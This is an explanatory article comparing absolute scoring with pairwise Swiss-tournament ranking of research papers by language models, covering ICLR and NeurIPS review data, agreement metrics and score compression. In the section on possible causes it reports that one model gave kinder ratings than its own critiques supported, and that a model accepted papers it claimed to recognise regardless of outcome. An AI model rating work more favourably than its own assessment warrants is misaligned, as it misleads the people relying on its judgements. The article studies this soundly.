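# Pairwise comparison and tournament ranking versus absolute scoring of research papers by language models

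## How papers are scored, compared and accepted

A large language model, a program trained on text that responds to written instructions (a prompt), can read a research paper and judge its quality. In absolute scoring, the model reads one paper and gives it a number on a fixed scale, usually 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two papers and chooses the better one. A single comparison provides little information, so researchers run a tournament, which consists of a schedule of comparisons over a set of papers and a rule that turns the results into a ranking. It is still an open question which method is more reliable. The answer matters in practice because machine-learning conferences are struggling to find enough reviewers. Most experiments on this question use submissions to those conferences, whose human scores and decisions are public.

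### From several reviews to one decision

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) have grown faster still, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026, according to its 2026 fact sheet.

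In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), who ran NeurIPS in 2021, describe how the conference reviewed 9,122 submissions with more than 8,000 reviewers, 708 area chairs and 95 senior area chairs. Nearly every paper had at least three reviews. Each reviewer wrote a summary and a critique, then chose an overall rating from 1 ("Trivial or wrong") to 10 (a seminal paper, in the top 5% of accepted work). A 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold and a 6 marginally above it. Authors had a week to reply, and the reviewers then discussed the paper and could change their scores. Each area chair handled a batch of papers. For each paper, the area chair wrote a meta-review that weighed the reviews, reply and discussion, and recommended a decision. Senior area chairs compared recommendations across area chairs to keep the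 standard even, and helped the program chairs make the final decisions. The conference accepted 2,334 papers, or 25.6%.

No formula connects the scores to the decision. In 2025, ICML told its area chairs to draw on the completed review forms and not just on average scores. ICLR's guide advises area chairs to list each point that reviewers raised and how the authors dealt with it. The average score still predicts most decisions. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) found that simply accepting every paper with a mean reviewer score of 6 or more matched the recorded decision on 87.8% of 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025.

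Acceptance rates depend on whether withdrawn papers are counted, because authors withdraw many papers after seeing the first reviews. ICLR's retrospective on 2026 gives an acceptance rate of 27.4%, or 5,355 of 19,525 submissions. Only 13,763 submissions reached a decision, and 38.9% of those were accepted. A judge who rejected every paper would therefore be right 73% of the time if all submissions are counted, and 61% if only decided papers are. A model's accuracy has to beat whichever of these baselines applies.

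NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but keeps those of rejected papers private unless the authors opt in. This makes its reviews a poor test for a model judge, which needs to be tested on both accepted and rejected papers. ICLR's public records include both. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, including 17,426 rejected and 7,474 withdrawn papers, with 134,912 reviews. (This is Feilian Huang, an independent researcher, not the Fan Huang who worked with Zhou.) The records contain only the final scores, from after the discussion, and the scale has changed. Reviewers could give any whole number from 1 to 10 in some early years, only 1, 3, 6 or 8 in 2020, and only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10 since 2022. There is also a risk that a model trained after the reviews went online was trained on them.

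### Three ways to ask a model

The sample prompts here are invented, though they follow the pattern of the ones that Huang and Zhou print. For absolute scoring:

> Here are the title and abstract of a conference submission. Weigh its novelty, soundness, clarity and importance, and give it one overall score from 1 (worthless) to 10 (outstanding). Explain the score in two sentences.

Group rating puts several papers, often five, into one prompt and still asks for a number on the fixed scale:

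> Here are five submissions, A to E. Look at all of them before giving each one its own score from 1 to 10.

Pairwise comparison drops the scale:

> Here are two submissions, A and B. Which is the better paper? Answer A, B or tie, and give your reason in one sentence.

The score a model gives a paper can depend a good deal on what else is in the prompt. One ICLR 2025 submission, on a way of mapping how a research field changes over time, got a 1 from all three of its reviewers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave it a 7 when it read the abstract alone. It gave the paper a 7 again when Huang and Zhou put it in a group of five papers that human reviewers had all rated between 1.0 and 1.4. In three more runs, with randomly chosen papers alongside it, the same paper got 5, 4 and 5. Huang and Zhou picked this case because it shows inflated scores so plainly, so it isn't evidence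 about averages. Plausibly, though, the model lowered the paper's score only when it had better papers to compare it with.

The drawback of pairwise comparison is the number of pairs. Six papers make 15 pairs, but the 11,603 submissions to ICLR 2025 make about 67 million, so any tournament at that scale can compare only a small sample of the pairs.

### Why comparing might be easier than grading

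The idea that people are better at comparing than grading is older than language models. *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) tested it on search results. The paper started from the premise that a grading scale creates extra work, because someone has to decide how many levels it has and what each one means, and the right label becomes less obvious as the scale gets finer. People choosing between two pages don't have to assign labels at all.

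Six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages worked through 51 queries from the company's search logs. For each query the researchers took the top five pages from three search engines, about 12 different pages on average. The assessors judged some queries on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect and others by picking the better of two pages, with no option to call a tie. (In a further version they could also say that one page was definitely better, an option they used inconsistently.)

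Two assessors who compared the same pair of pages chose the same one about 76% of the time. To measure agreement on grades in the same way, Carterette and colleagues turned the grades into preferences, so that a Good page beat a Fair one, and broke ties as if by a coin flip. Agreement on these preferences was about 66%. Assessors agreed less often on the exact grade. When one graded a page Good, another also graded it Good only 29% of the time and graded it Fair 35% of the time. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 2.87 seconds per judgement against 6.33 for grading. Part of that gain comes from seeing the same page repeatedly, but a comparison still took only 3.89 seconds when an assessor was seeing a page for the first time.

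The coin flips matter to this result. Comparison stays ahead if assessors would have agreed on up to about 70% of the pairs they had graded equal, but grading does better if they would have agreed on more than 80%. The lower figure seems more likely, since assessors agreed on only 76% of pairs overall and pairs with equal grades are presumably harder. The finding probably holds, but only for six people assessing web pages.

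Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, applied the argument to language models that judge research papers. They start from the claim that evaluators in general are more reliable at choosing between two items than at scoring one, and add that combining many comparisons might cancel out personal rating habits. The point about habits applies much more to a committee than to a single model. When different people grade different papers, a harsh grader lowers the ranking of the papers in their batch. A single model that grades every paper is equally harsh or generous to all of them, so the scores shift but the order stays the same. Comparison could still help a model for another reason, for instance if its scores are so close together that most papers tie, but evidence about people can't establish whether it does.

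### Ordering and placement

Whether a model agrees with reviewers depends heavily on the measure. A simple example has two hypothetical models and six papers with human scores from 3 to 8, at a conference that accepts papers scoring 6 or more.

| Paper | Human score | Decision | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | reject | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | reject | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | reject | 7 | 3 |
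| 4 | 6 | accept | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | accept | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | accept | 8 | 7 |

Spearman's rho measures the correlation between two rankings, from -1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Each score is replaced by its rank, with tied papers sharing the average of their ranks, and rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Model A's ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 5.5, against 1 to 6 for the human scores. Its rho is 0.96, below 1 only because of the ties. Model B's order is almost unrelated to the human one, and its rho is 0.03.

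AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one, counting a tie as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. Three accepted and three rejected papers make nine such pairs. Model A gets eight right and ties on the ninth (papers 3 and 4), so its AUC is 8.5/9, or 0.94. Model B gets five right, so its AUC is 5/9, or 0.56. For comparison, Huang predicted real ICLR decisions with an AUC of 0.933, using the year and the mean and spread of the reviewers' own scores.

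Cohen's kappa needs actual decisions, so it needs a threshold. It measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but decided at random. With a threshold of 6, Model A accepts all six papers and agrees with the conference on half of them. Any judge who accepted every paper would do the same, so chance agreement is also one half and kappa is 0. With a threshold of 7, the model rejects papers 1 and 2, wrongly accepts paper 3, and agrees with the conference on five of six. Chance agreement is still one half, so kappa rises to (0.83 − 0.50)/0.50, or about 0.67, although the model's judgement of the papers has not changed.

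At the original threshold of 6, Model B accepts papers 2, 4 and 6, which gives it four correct decisions out of six and a kappa of 0.33. Anyone comparing the two models only at that threshold would prefer the model whose ranking is close to random.

Rho and AUC depend only on ordering, meaning which papers rank above which. Kappa also depends on placement, meaning where the scores lie relative to the acceptance threshold. One way to separate the two is to use a base-rate-matched threshold, chosen so that the model rejects the same share of papers as the conference did. When scores tie, the match may only be approximate. Model A, for example, rejects two papers at a threshold of 7 and four at a threshold of 8, and no threshold makes it reject exactly three.

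Language models tend to crowd their absolute scores into a narrow part of the scale (score compression), often above the acceptance line, much as Model A does. Tournament results have no natural place on a 1-to-10 scale, so the researcher has to rescale them, and the rescaling determines where they fall. Huang and Zhou warn from their own results that a single fixed threshold then ranks methods largely by where their scores fall on the scale. The wording of their scoring prompt adds to the problem, because it described 5 to 6 as borderline and 7 to 8 as accept, while their fixed rule counted every 6 as an acceptance.

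### How far reviewers agree with one another

All three measures use the human verdict as the right answer, but human verdicts on papers are noisy. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS in 2021, where Beygelzimer and colleagues duplicated a random 10% of submissions and sent the two copies of each to separate committees, each with its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees did not know about the duplication. Of these papers, 882 were still under consideration when the first reviews went out.

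The two sets of committees accepted 206 and 195 of the papers, an average rate of 22.7%, and disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The committees' average final scores correlated at 0.586. An earlier run in 2014, with 166 papers, gave similar results, with 25.9% disagreement.

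Those figures give a kappa of about 0.34. This is slightly too high, because the 882 papers include 118 whose authors withdrew both copies, and these count as agreement. Huang excludes them and gets 26.6% disagreement, which lowers kappa to about 0.31.

Much of the disagreement was mild. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down a category, and if near misses of that kind count as agreement, the inconsistent share falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. When the organisers asked the chairs of disputed papers about them, 48% of the responses were that the paper was borderline and there had been no real dispute. The committees agreed no better on the top papers, though. One set chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. Authors may have distorted the results slightly, since some wrote a full reply only for the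 copy with the better scores.

Nobody has run this experiment at ICLR, where most tests of model judges take place. In exploratory work, Huang estimated its outcome by simulating second committees from the public scores, and got 24.2% disagreement for 2025 with four reviewers per paper. When Huang checked the method against the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, it gave 21.9%, below the 26.6% the experiment had found, so the true rate at ICLR may well be higher.

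Huang and Zhou measured the noise in the ICLR 2025 scores more directly. They found that a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.327, meaning that about a third of the variation in scores comes from differences between papers and the rest from differences between reviewers of the same paper. The mean of the four or so reviews that a paper receives has a reliability of 0.663. This limits how well any judge, human or machine, can match the recorded means. Even a judge who knew the average score that unlimited reviewers would give each paper would reach a rho of only about 0.815, because each recorded mean comes from so few reviews. The limit rises to 0.951 for a set of 232 papers that Huang and Zhou chose to cover the whole scale, because those papers are further apart on it.

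Another reviewer is a more modest standard of comparison. Huang and Zhou compared one ICLR reviewer's score with the mean of the others' scores on the same paper and found a rho of 0.445 and a kappa of 0.341. Surprisingly, the lone reviewer matched colleagues about as well as one full NeurIPS committee matched another. Differences between the conferences and their acceptance rates may explain some of this. ICLR's recorded scores also date from after the discussion, when reviewers had read one another's opinions and could adjust their own. The paired NeurIPS committees never spoke to each other, so each judged papers without knowing the other's opinions, as does a model that reads only the paper.

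## Why language models give most papers similar scores

### The reviewer in The AI Scientist

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the first complete systems for absolute scoring. Its program generates research ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results as papers, so the team needed a cheap way to grade those papers.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reviewed the papers. It received each paper's text, the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines and one example review from ICLR. It wrote a structured review with lists of strengths and weaknesses, scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score, a confidence level and a provisional decision to accept or reject. GPT-4o then reread and revised its review over five rounds of self-reflection. The system collected five such reviews of each paper, and GPT-4o, acting as area chair, merged them into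 one. A review cost 25 to 50 cents.

Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 submissions to ICLR 2022. GPT-4o's own decisions matched the conference's on 70% of papers, compared with 59% for rejecting everything. But GPT-4o rejected 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted. Lu and colleagues therefore ignored its decisions and counted any overall score of 6 or more as an acceptance. Accuracy fell to 66%, but the reviewer now accepted 61% of the papers ICLR had accepted and rejected 69% of those it had rejected. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of those two shares, was 65%, compared with 50% for rejecting everything. Lu and colleagues put the balanced accuracy of the NeurIPS 2021 committees at 66% and called their reviewer's performance near-human.

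That comparison measures yes-or-no decisions rather than how well the scores rank papers. The AUC that Lu and colleagues report doesn't measure ranking either, because for each model it equals balanced accuracy, as it does when AUC is calculated from yes-or-no verdicts. They also found a correlation of 0.18 between the model's score and the mean reviewer score, compared with 0.14 between the scores of two reviewers of the same paper. But a mean is less noisy than a single review and so easier to predict, which favors the model in this comparison.

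Other models behaved very differently as reviewers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, so Lu and colleagues had to raise its acceptance threshold to a score of 8 to get usable decisions. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, rejected nearly every paper.

The system's later version accepts too many papers, the opposite fault to GPT-4o's. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) kept the five reviews and the area-chair step but switched to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. Balanced accuracy was 69% on ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in o4-mini's training data, and 66% on papers from 2025, which could not have been. On the 2025 papers, the reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of rejected submissions and wrongly rejected 17% of accepted ones. For the human committees at NeurIPS,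 those figures were 17% and 52%. The reviewer's error rates imply that it accepted about 66% of the 2025 papers in the test, of which ICLR had accepted 44%.

### Which models still inflate

Some models accept almost every paper they review. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, had six OpenAI models review 137 manuscripts from PeerRead, an open dataset of papers with their human reviews. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each accepted more than 98% of them. The human acceptance rate was about 67%, and o3 and GPT-5 came close to it. Even those two did badly at picking the right papers, so a realistic acceptance rate doesn't show that a model judges papers well.

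*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from twelve models, made by five companies, with the mean human scores for 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. The sample was balanced across decisions and research areas, and every model received the same prompt and used each conference's own rating scale. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from December 2024, scored papers above the mean human score by 1.50 points on ICLR 2023, 1.81 on ICLR 2025 and 2.43 on NeurIPS 2022. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored papers below it by 0.45 and 0.54 points on the two ICLR sets.

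Llama-3.3-70B gave 97% of the ICLR 2025 papers an 8 or higher, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (a small Google model from May 2026) gave 86% of them such a score, GPT-5.4 gave 4%, and GPT-5.4-mini gave none. About a quarter of these ICLR papers were rejections and half were talks or spotlights, so neither extreme is reasonable.

Li and colleagues tested mostly small models. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) used larger ones: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 100 papers accepted as talks ("orals"), 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected from ICLR 2026, matched them by topic and removed every trace of the decision from the PDFs. Each model rated every paper once, with a score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

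| Median score | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (mean per paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini therefore scored rejected papers about two points higher than human reviewers did, while the other two models scored them close to the human level. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but unlike human reviewers, none gave orals reliably higher scores than posters.

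The test that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez used counts the pairs in which an accepted paper outscores a rejected one, so dividing the count by the number of pairs gives the AUC. Their 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers form 20,000 pairs, yet the highest published count, for the human reviewers, is 4,580. The counts and significance levels fit 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers much better, which suggests that the tests covered only half the sample. If so, the AUC is about 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.92 for the human scores.

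The newest evidence shows that many recent models are too harsh. For *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) ran twenty models in November 2026 on submissions to ICLR 2027 that were still under review, so no model could have known the outcome. ICLR had by then moved to a four-point scale: clear rejection, weak rejection, weak acceptance and clear acceptance. The main sample was 24 papers, spread across low, middling and high human ratings.

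| Reviewer | Share of ratings on the accept side |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% each |
| Eight OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 | 0% to 29% |

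The figures from 24 papers are rough, but larger random samples confirm the extremes. Opus 4.6 put 62% of 183 random submissions on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 put 10%. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 68% of 60 submissions, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepted 15%. Human reviewers chose the accept side in about 24% of all first reviews at ICLR 2027. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the only newer model that clearly still inflates its scores, with an accept rate nearly three times the human rate.

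Opus 4.6 looks lenient in Guo's test but close to human in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's. Much of the difference seems to come from the papers used. When Guo gave Opus 4.6 papers from ICLR 2026, it put only 28% of those it didn't claim to recognise on the accept side. It accepted all 11 that it claimed to recognise, although three had been rejected and one withdrawn. Based on its acceptance rate for similar papers, it would have accepted about five. Results on papers with public decisions can therefore reflect memory, or a false sense of familiarity, as well as judgement. An estimate of how much a model inflates scores also applies only to the papers and scale used to measure it.

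### Harsh models crowd their scores too

Newer models mostly no longer inflate scores, but they still compress them into a narrow range. In Guo's main sample, the twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. Human reviewers also favoured these middle ratings, but less strongly, using them in 60 of 72 reviews.

Models often give almost every paper the same rating. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two of OpenAI's strongest models, each gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers. Guo then tried papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 16 of these 20 papers a rating on the reject side of the scale, and GPT-6 Astra gave 18 of 20 such a rating. A reader therefore learns very little about a paper from a 2 by either model. On ICLR 2026 papers that had been accepted or rejected, the two models' ratings had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, no better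 than chance.

Scores also cluster on the older ten-point scales, though less severely. None of the three models in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study gave a 0 or a 10, while human reviewers gave both.

### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is that whole-number scores create ties. Guo tested this by asking each model, after its review, for the paper's percentile among all submissions, from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. With percentiles instead of ratings, AUC on the ICLR 2026 papers rose from 0.49 to 0.66 for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 0.51 to 0.72 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.84 to 0.92 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models could evidently distinguish between more papers than their ratings showed.

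The ties arise because models use only one or two of the values on the scale, not because the scale has too few. Guo also sorted the percentiles into four groups, in the same proportions as human reviewers' four ratings, and the models agreed with reviewers as well as before. Four values are therefore enough if a model spreads papers across them.

Models may be biased towards particular numbers, though the evidence is indirect. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an 8 or more to 0.3% of the NeurIPS 2022 papers but to 47% of the ICLR 2023 papers. The NeurIPS scale included a 7 but the ICLR scale jumped from 6 to 8, so a model that leaned towards 7 would have had to choose 6 or 8 for the ICLR papers. However, the papers also differed, and GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 72% to 30%. A proper test would keep the papers the same and change only the labels on the scale.

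The favoured number certainly changes between versions of a model. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to 18 of 22 papers and Opus 5.5 gave a 2 to 21 of 24, although on a separate set of 57 papers their percentiles correlated at 0.73. The two versions largely agree on which papers are better, but they draw the line for acceptance in different places. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to any paper it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while later versions of Opus required the 52nd to the 58th. (These cut-offs fit the ratings almost perfectly, which is less impressive than it sounds, because each model gave its percentile after its rating and could keep the two consistent.)

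A third suggestion is that models are reluctant to reject papers. Verma and Landrum gave their six models a psychological questionnaire about values. All six emphasised concern for others and openness to change over tradition and self-interest, which Verma and Landrum argue is a poor match for the values behind peer review. This can't be the whole explanation, because o3 and GPT-5 had the same general profile yet accepted papers at close to the human rate.

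Guo tested this more directly by separating the critique from the rating. He removed every score and every remark about acceptance from Opus 4.6's reviews, then had Opus 4.6 rate the remaining critiques in a new session. Its ratings favored acceptance for 36% of 22 papers, compared with 82% in the original reviews. When it could also see the papers, the figure was 64%. Opus 4.6 therefore seems to have chosen kinder ratings than its criticisms supported. GPT-6 Sol doesn't seem to have done so, since it accepted 29% of papers in its original reviews and 38% when it rated its critiques alongside the papers. Reluctance to reject may explain some of the inflation in particular models, but it can't explain why a model that rejects nearly everything gives so many papers the same score.

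Much of the change between versions came from the critiques. On 79 papers, replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the accept share by 35 percentage points, both on average when the two Opus versions did the rating and when GPT-6.1 Sol did it. The drop was still 24 points after another model rewrote all the critiques in neutral language. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. Most of the extra weaknesses seem genuine, since GPT-6.1 Sol checked 30 papers and found support in the text for 83% of Opus 5.5's criticisms and 87% of Opus 4.6's, although this check also relied on a language model.

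If a model wrote similar reviews for strong and weak papers, it would also tend to give them similar scores. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of automated reviewers, compared the text of reviews of accepted and rejected papers on several measures. Human reviews differed between the two groups, but among five automated systems, only one system showed a significant difference, and only on one measure. The benchmark's measures cover the text of the reviews rather than the scores, so it is plausible but not demonstrated that similar reviews contribute to similar scores.

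### Remedies that keep absolute scoring

Averaging repeated runs helps only if a model's scores vary randomly from run to run. If a model gives a paper a 2 every time, the average is also 2. Lu and colleagues found that combining five GPT-4o reviews made the result steadier but hardly more accurate. Newer models' scores vary even less between runs. When Guo ran the models on the same papers twice, the percentiles from the two runs correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5.

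Averaging scores from different models could help more, but those scores agree with each other more than with human reviewers' scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 papers from ICLR 2026. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, but only at 0.26 and 0.12 with those of individual human reviewers. Some of that gap reflects noise in the human scores, since two human reviewers' scores correlated at just 0.14. Averaging would still preserve any bias the models share.

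Another remedy is to use the expected score. Before a model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual procedure discards these probabilities. The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one paper probabilities of 0.04, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.01 for ratings of 1 to 4, and gives another 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 and 0. It would most likely print a 2 for both, but the expected scores are 2.38 and 1.90, so the first paper ranks higher. The method requires access to the probabilities, and it helps only if small differences between them reflect differences in quality. The scores also stay close together, which doesn't harm the ranking but leaves the problem of where to place each paper on the scale.

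Asking a model for a percentile gives a finer score without access to the probabilities, and Guo compared these percentiles with human reviews. For each paper, he picked one of its three human reviews at random and tested how well that review and the model's percentile each correlated with the mean of the other two. Opus 5.5's percentiles reached a rho of 0.44 on 99 papers, against 0.23 for the human reviewers. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32 on 119 papers, against 0.14 for the human reviewers. With samples this small, the true advantage could be zero in each case. Guo has also registered a test of the percentiles against the final ICLR 2027 decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

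Even when scoring in percentiles, some models rate award-winning papers about the same as ordinary submissions. GPT-6.1 Sol gave both the award winners and the main sample of ordinary submissions a median percentile of 56.5. GPT-6 Astra gave the award winners a median of 59 and the main sample 58. Gemini 4 Argon did separate the groups, with medians of 77 and 58, so the problem lies with particular models rather than with percentile scoring itself.

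Researchers can also calibrate a model against human labels. One way is to have it score several criteria separately, such as originality and soundness, then use papers with known human scores to set each criterion's weight. The weights can correct a model that overemphasizes one criterion, but they can't recover distinctions missing from the criterion scores. This limits what calibration can do for the GPT models in Guo's test, which never gave the top soundness score of 3. Rigid scoring rubrics may move a model further from human reviewers, while a conference's official guidelines can bring it closer, according to Haowen Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), cited by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez.

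Better instructions mostly correct the overall level of a model's scores and do little to improve its ranking of the papers. Guo summarises an experiment by Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), who added guidance for area chairs to the prompt. The average gap between model and human scores shrank from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation only rose from 0.377 to 0.387. Moving the acceptance threshold doesn't improve the ranking either.

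Telling a model what share of papers should score highly doesn't always bring its scores closer to that share. Guo told Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and asked them to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30%. Opus 5.5 still gave those scores to 12% of papers, while Opus 4.6 went from 82% to 92%. Each model read one paper at a time, so it couldn't count how many papers it had already accepted or compare the next one with them.

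## A Swiss-system tournament for ranking research ideas (2024)

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested whether a language model can produce research ideas as good as those of experts. More than 100 researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas for the study or reviewed them blind. The competing model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, such as factuality and coding. Most were near-duplicates, leaving about 200 distinct ideas per topic, which the model expanded into project proposals. The human study had room for only 49 of these proposals, between 4 and 11 per topic, so the team used pairwise comparison to rank them automatically and pick the best.

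### Finding a judge

Nobody had scored the new proposals, so Si and colleagues tested candidate judges on papers whose review outcomes they knew. They collected 1,200 ICLR 2024 submissions about language models and converted them into the format of their proposals, which has sections for the problem, motivation, method and experiment plan, but not for results. When they asked models to predict scores or decisions directly, the predictions were poorly calibrated. Poor calibration mainly concerns where predictions fall on the scale, not how they order the papers, so it doesn't by itself justify using comparisons instead.

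Si and colleagues then randomly paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked models which one ICLR had accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in 71.4% of pairs, Claude 3 Opus in 63.5% and GPT-4o in 61.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking the model to reason step by step did not significantly improve accuracy. They therefore used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain prompt, so the same model wrote and judged the proposals.

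### How the Swiss system works

Comparing every pair of the 1,200 papers would take 719,400 comparisons. In the Swiss system, a tournament format from chess, there is a fixed number of rounds, and each paper faces one opponent with a similar record in each round. Five rounds take 3,000 comparisons.

The rules of Swiss-system tournaments vary a little. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, describes a version that ranks 150 documents with a language model as judge. The first round pairs documents at random, and each winner gets a point. Before every later round, the program sorts the documents by points, shuffling ties so that their earlier order doesn't carry over. Starting from the lowest, it pairs each document with the unpaired one closest in points that it hasn't already met. If a document has no permissible opponent left, as can happen late in the tournament, it sits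 out the round. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas generated by models, instead gives an entry without an opponent a free point.

An invented three-round tournament has eight papers, labeled A to H from best to worst according to human reviewers. The winner of each pair is listed first.

| Round | Results | Points after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–F, B–C, D–H, G–E | 1: A, B, D, G. 0: C, E, F, H |
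| 2 | A–B, D–G, C–E, F–H | 2: A, D. 1: B, C, F, G. 0: E, H |
| 3 | A–D, B–G, C–F, E–H | 3: A. 2: B, C, D. 1: E, F, G. 0: H |

The judge's only mistake is preferring G to E in round 1. Round 2 pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. In round 3, A plays D because both have two points. B, C, F and G have one point each. B has already played C, so B plays G and C plays F.

A finishes first, followed by B, C and D tied, then E, F and G tied, then H. This order does not contradict the human one, although the judge compared only 12 of the 28 possible pairs and got one wrong. Six pairs of papers remain tied, however. Chess tournaments often break such ties by adding up the points of each player's opponents. B's opponents have a total of six points, compared with four for C's and four for D's, so B moves ahead. The same rule puts E behind F and G, because E's opponents have a total of three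 points, compared with five for F's and five for G's. E faced opponents with poor records because of its undeserved loss in round 1, so the tie-break introduces an error into the ranking that was not visible from the points alone.

Ties become a bigger problem in large pools. Five rounds allow only six different totals, and if half the papers with the same score win in each round, 750 of 1,200 papers finish on two or three points. Huang and Zhou found 14.8% of pairs still tied after a longer Swiss tournament. Instead of counting points, Zhang and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a hidden quality value for every paper from all the results at once.

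### Checking the ranker

As a check, Si and colleagues ran the tournament on the 1,200 ICLR papers and compared the mean review scores of the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked papers.

| Rounds played | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, top ten | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
| Mean score, bottom ten | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Difference | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

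The top ten papers outscored the bottom ten every time, so the ranking contains some information about quality. Si and colleagues chose five rounds because that gave the largest gap between the two groups, 1.73 points. They made that choice using the same papers on which they measured the gap, so it is probably larger than five rounds would produce on new papers.

The figures are also erratic. After one round, 600 papers share first place and the top ten are just ten of those, yet their mean of 6.28 is higher than the means after two, three, four and six rounds. Even after five rounds, about 38 papers should still be unbeaten, and the tie-break decides which ten make the top ten. Groups of ten are too small to show that a sixth round makes the ranking worse. Comparing the two extremes also doesn't test the middle of the ranking, where most papers lie.

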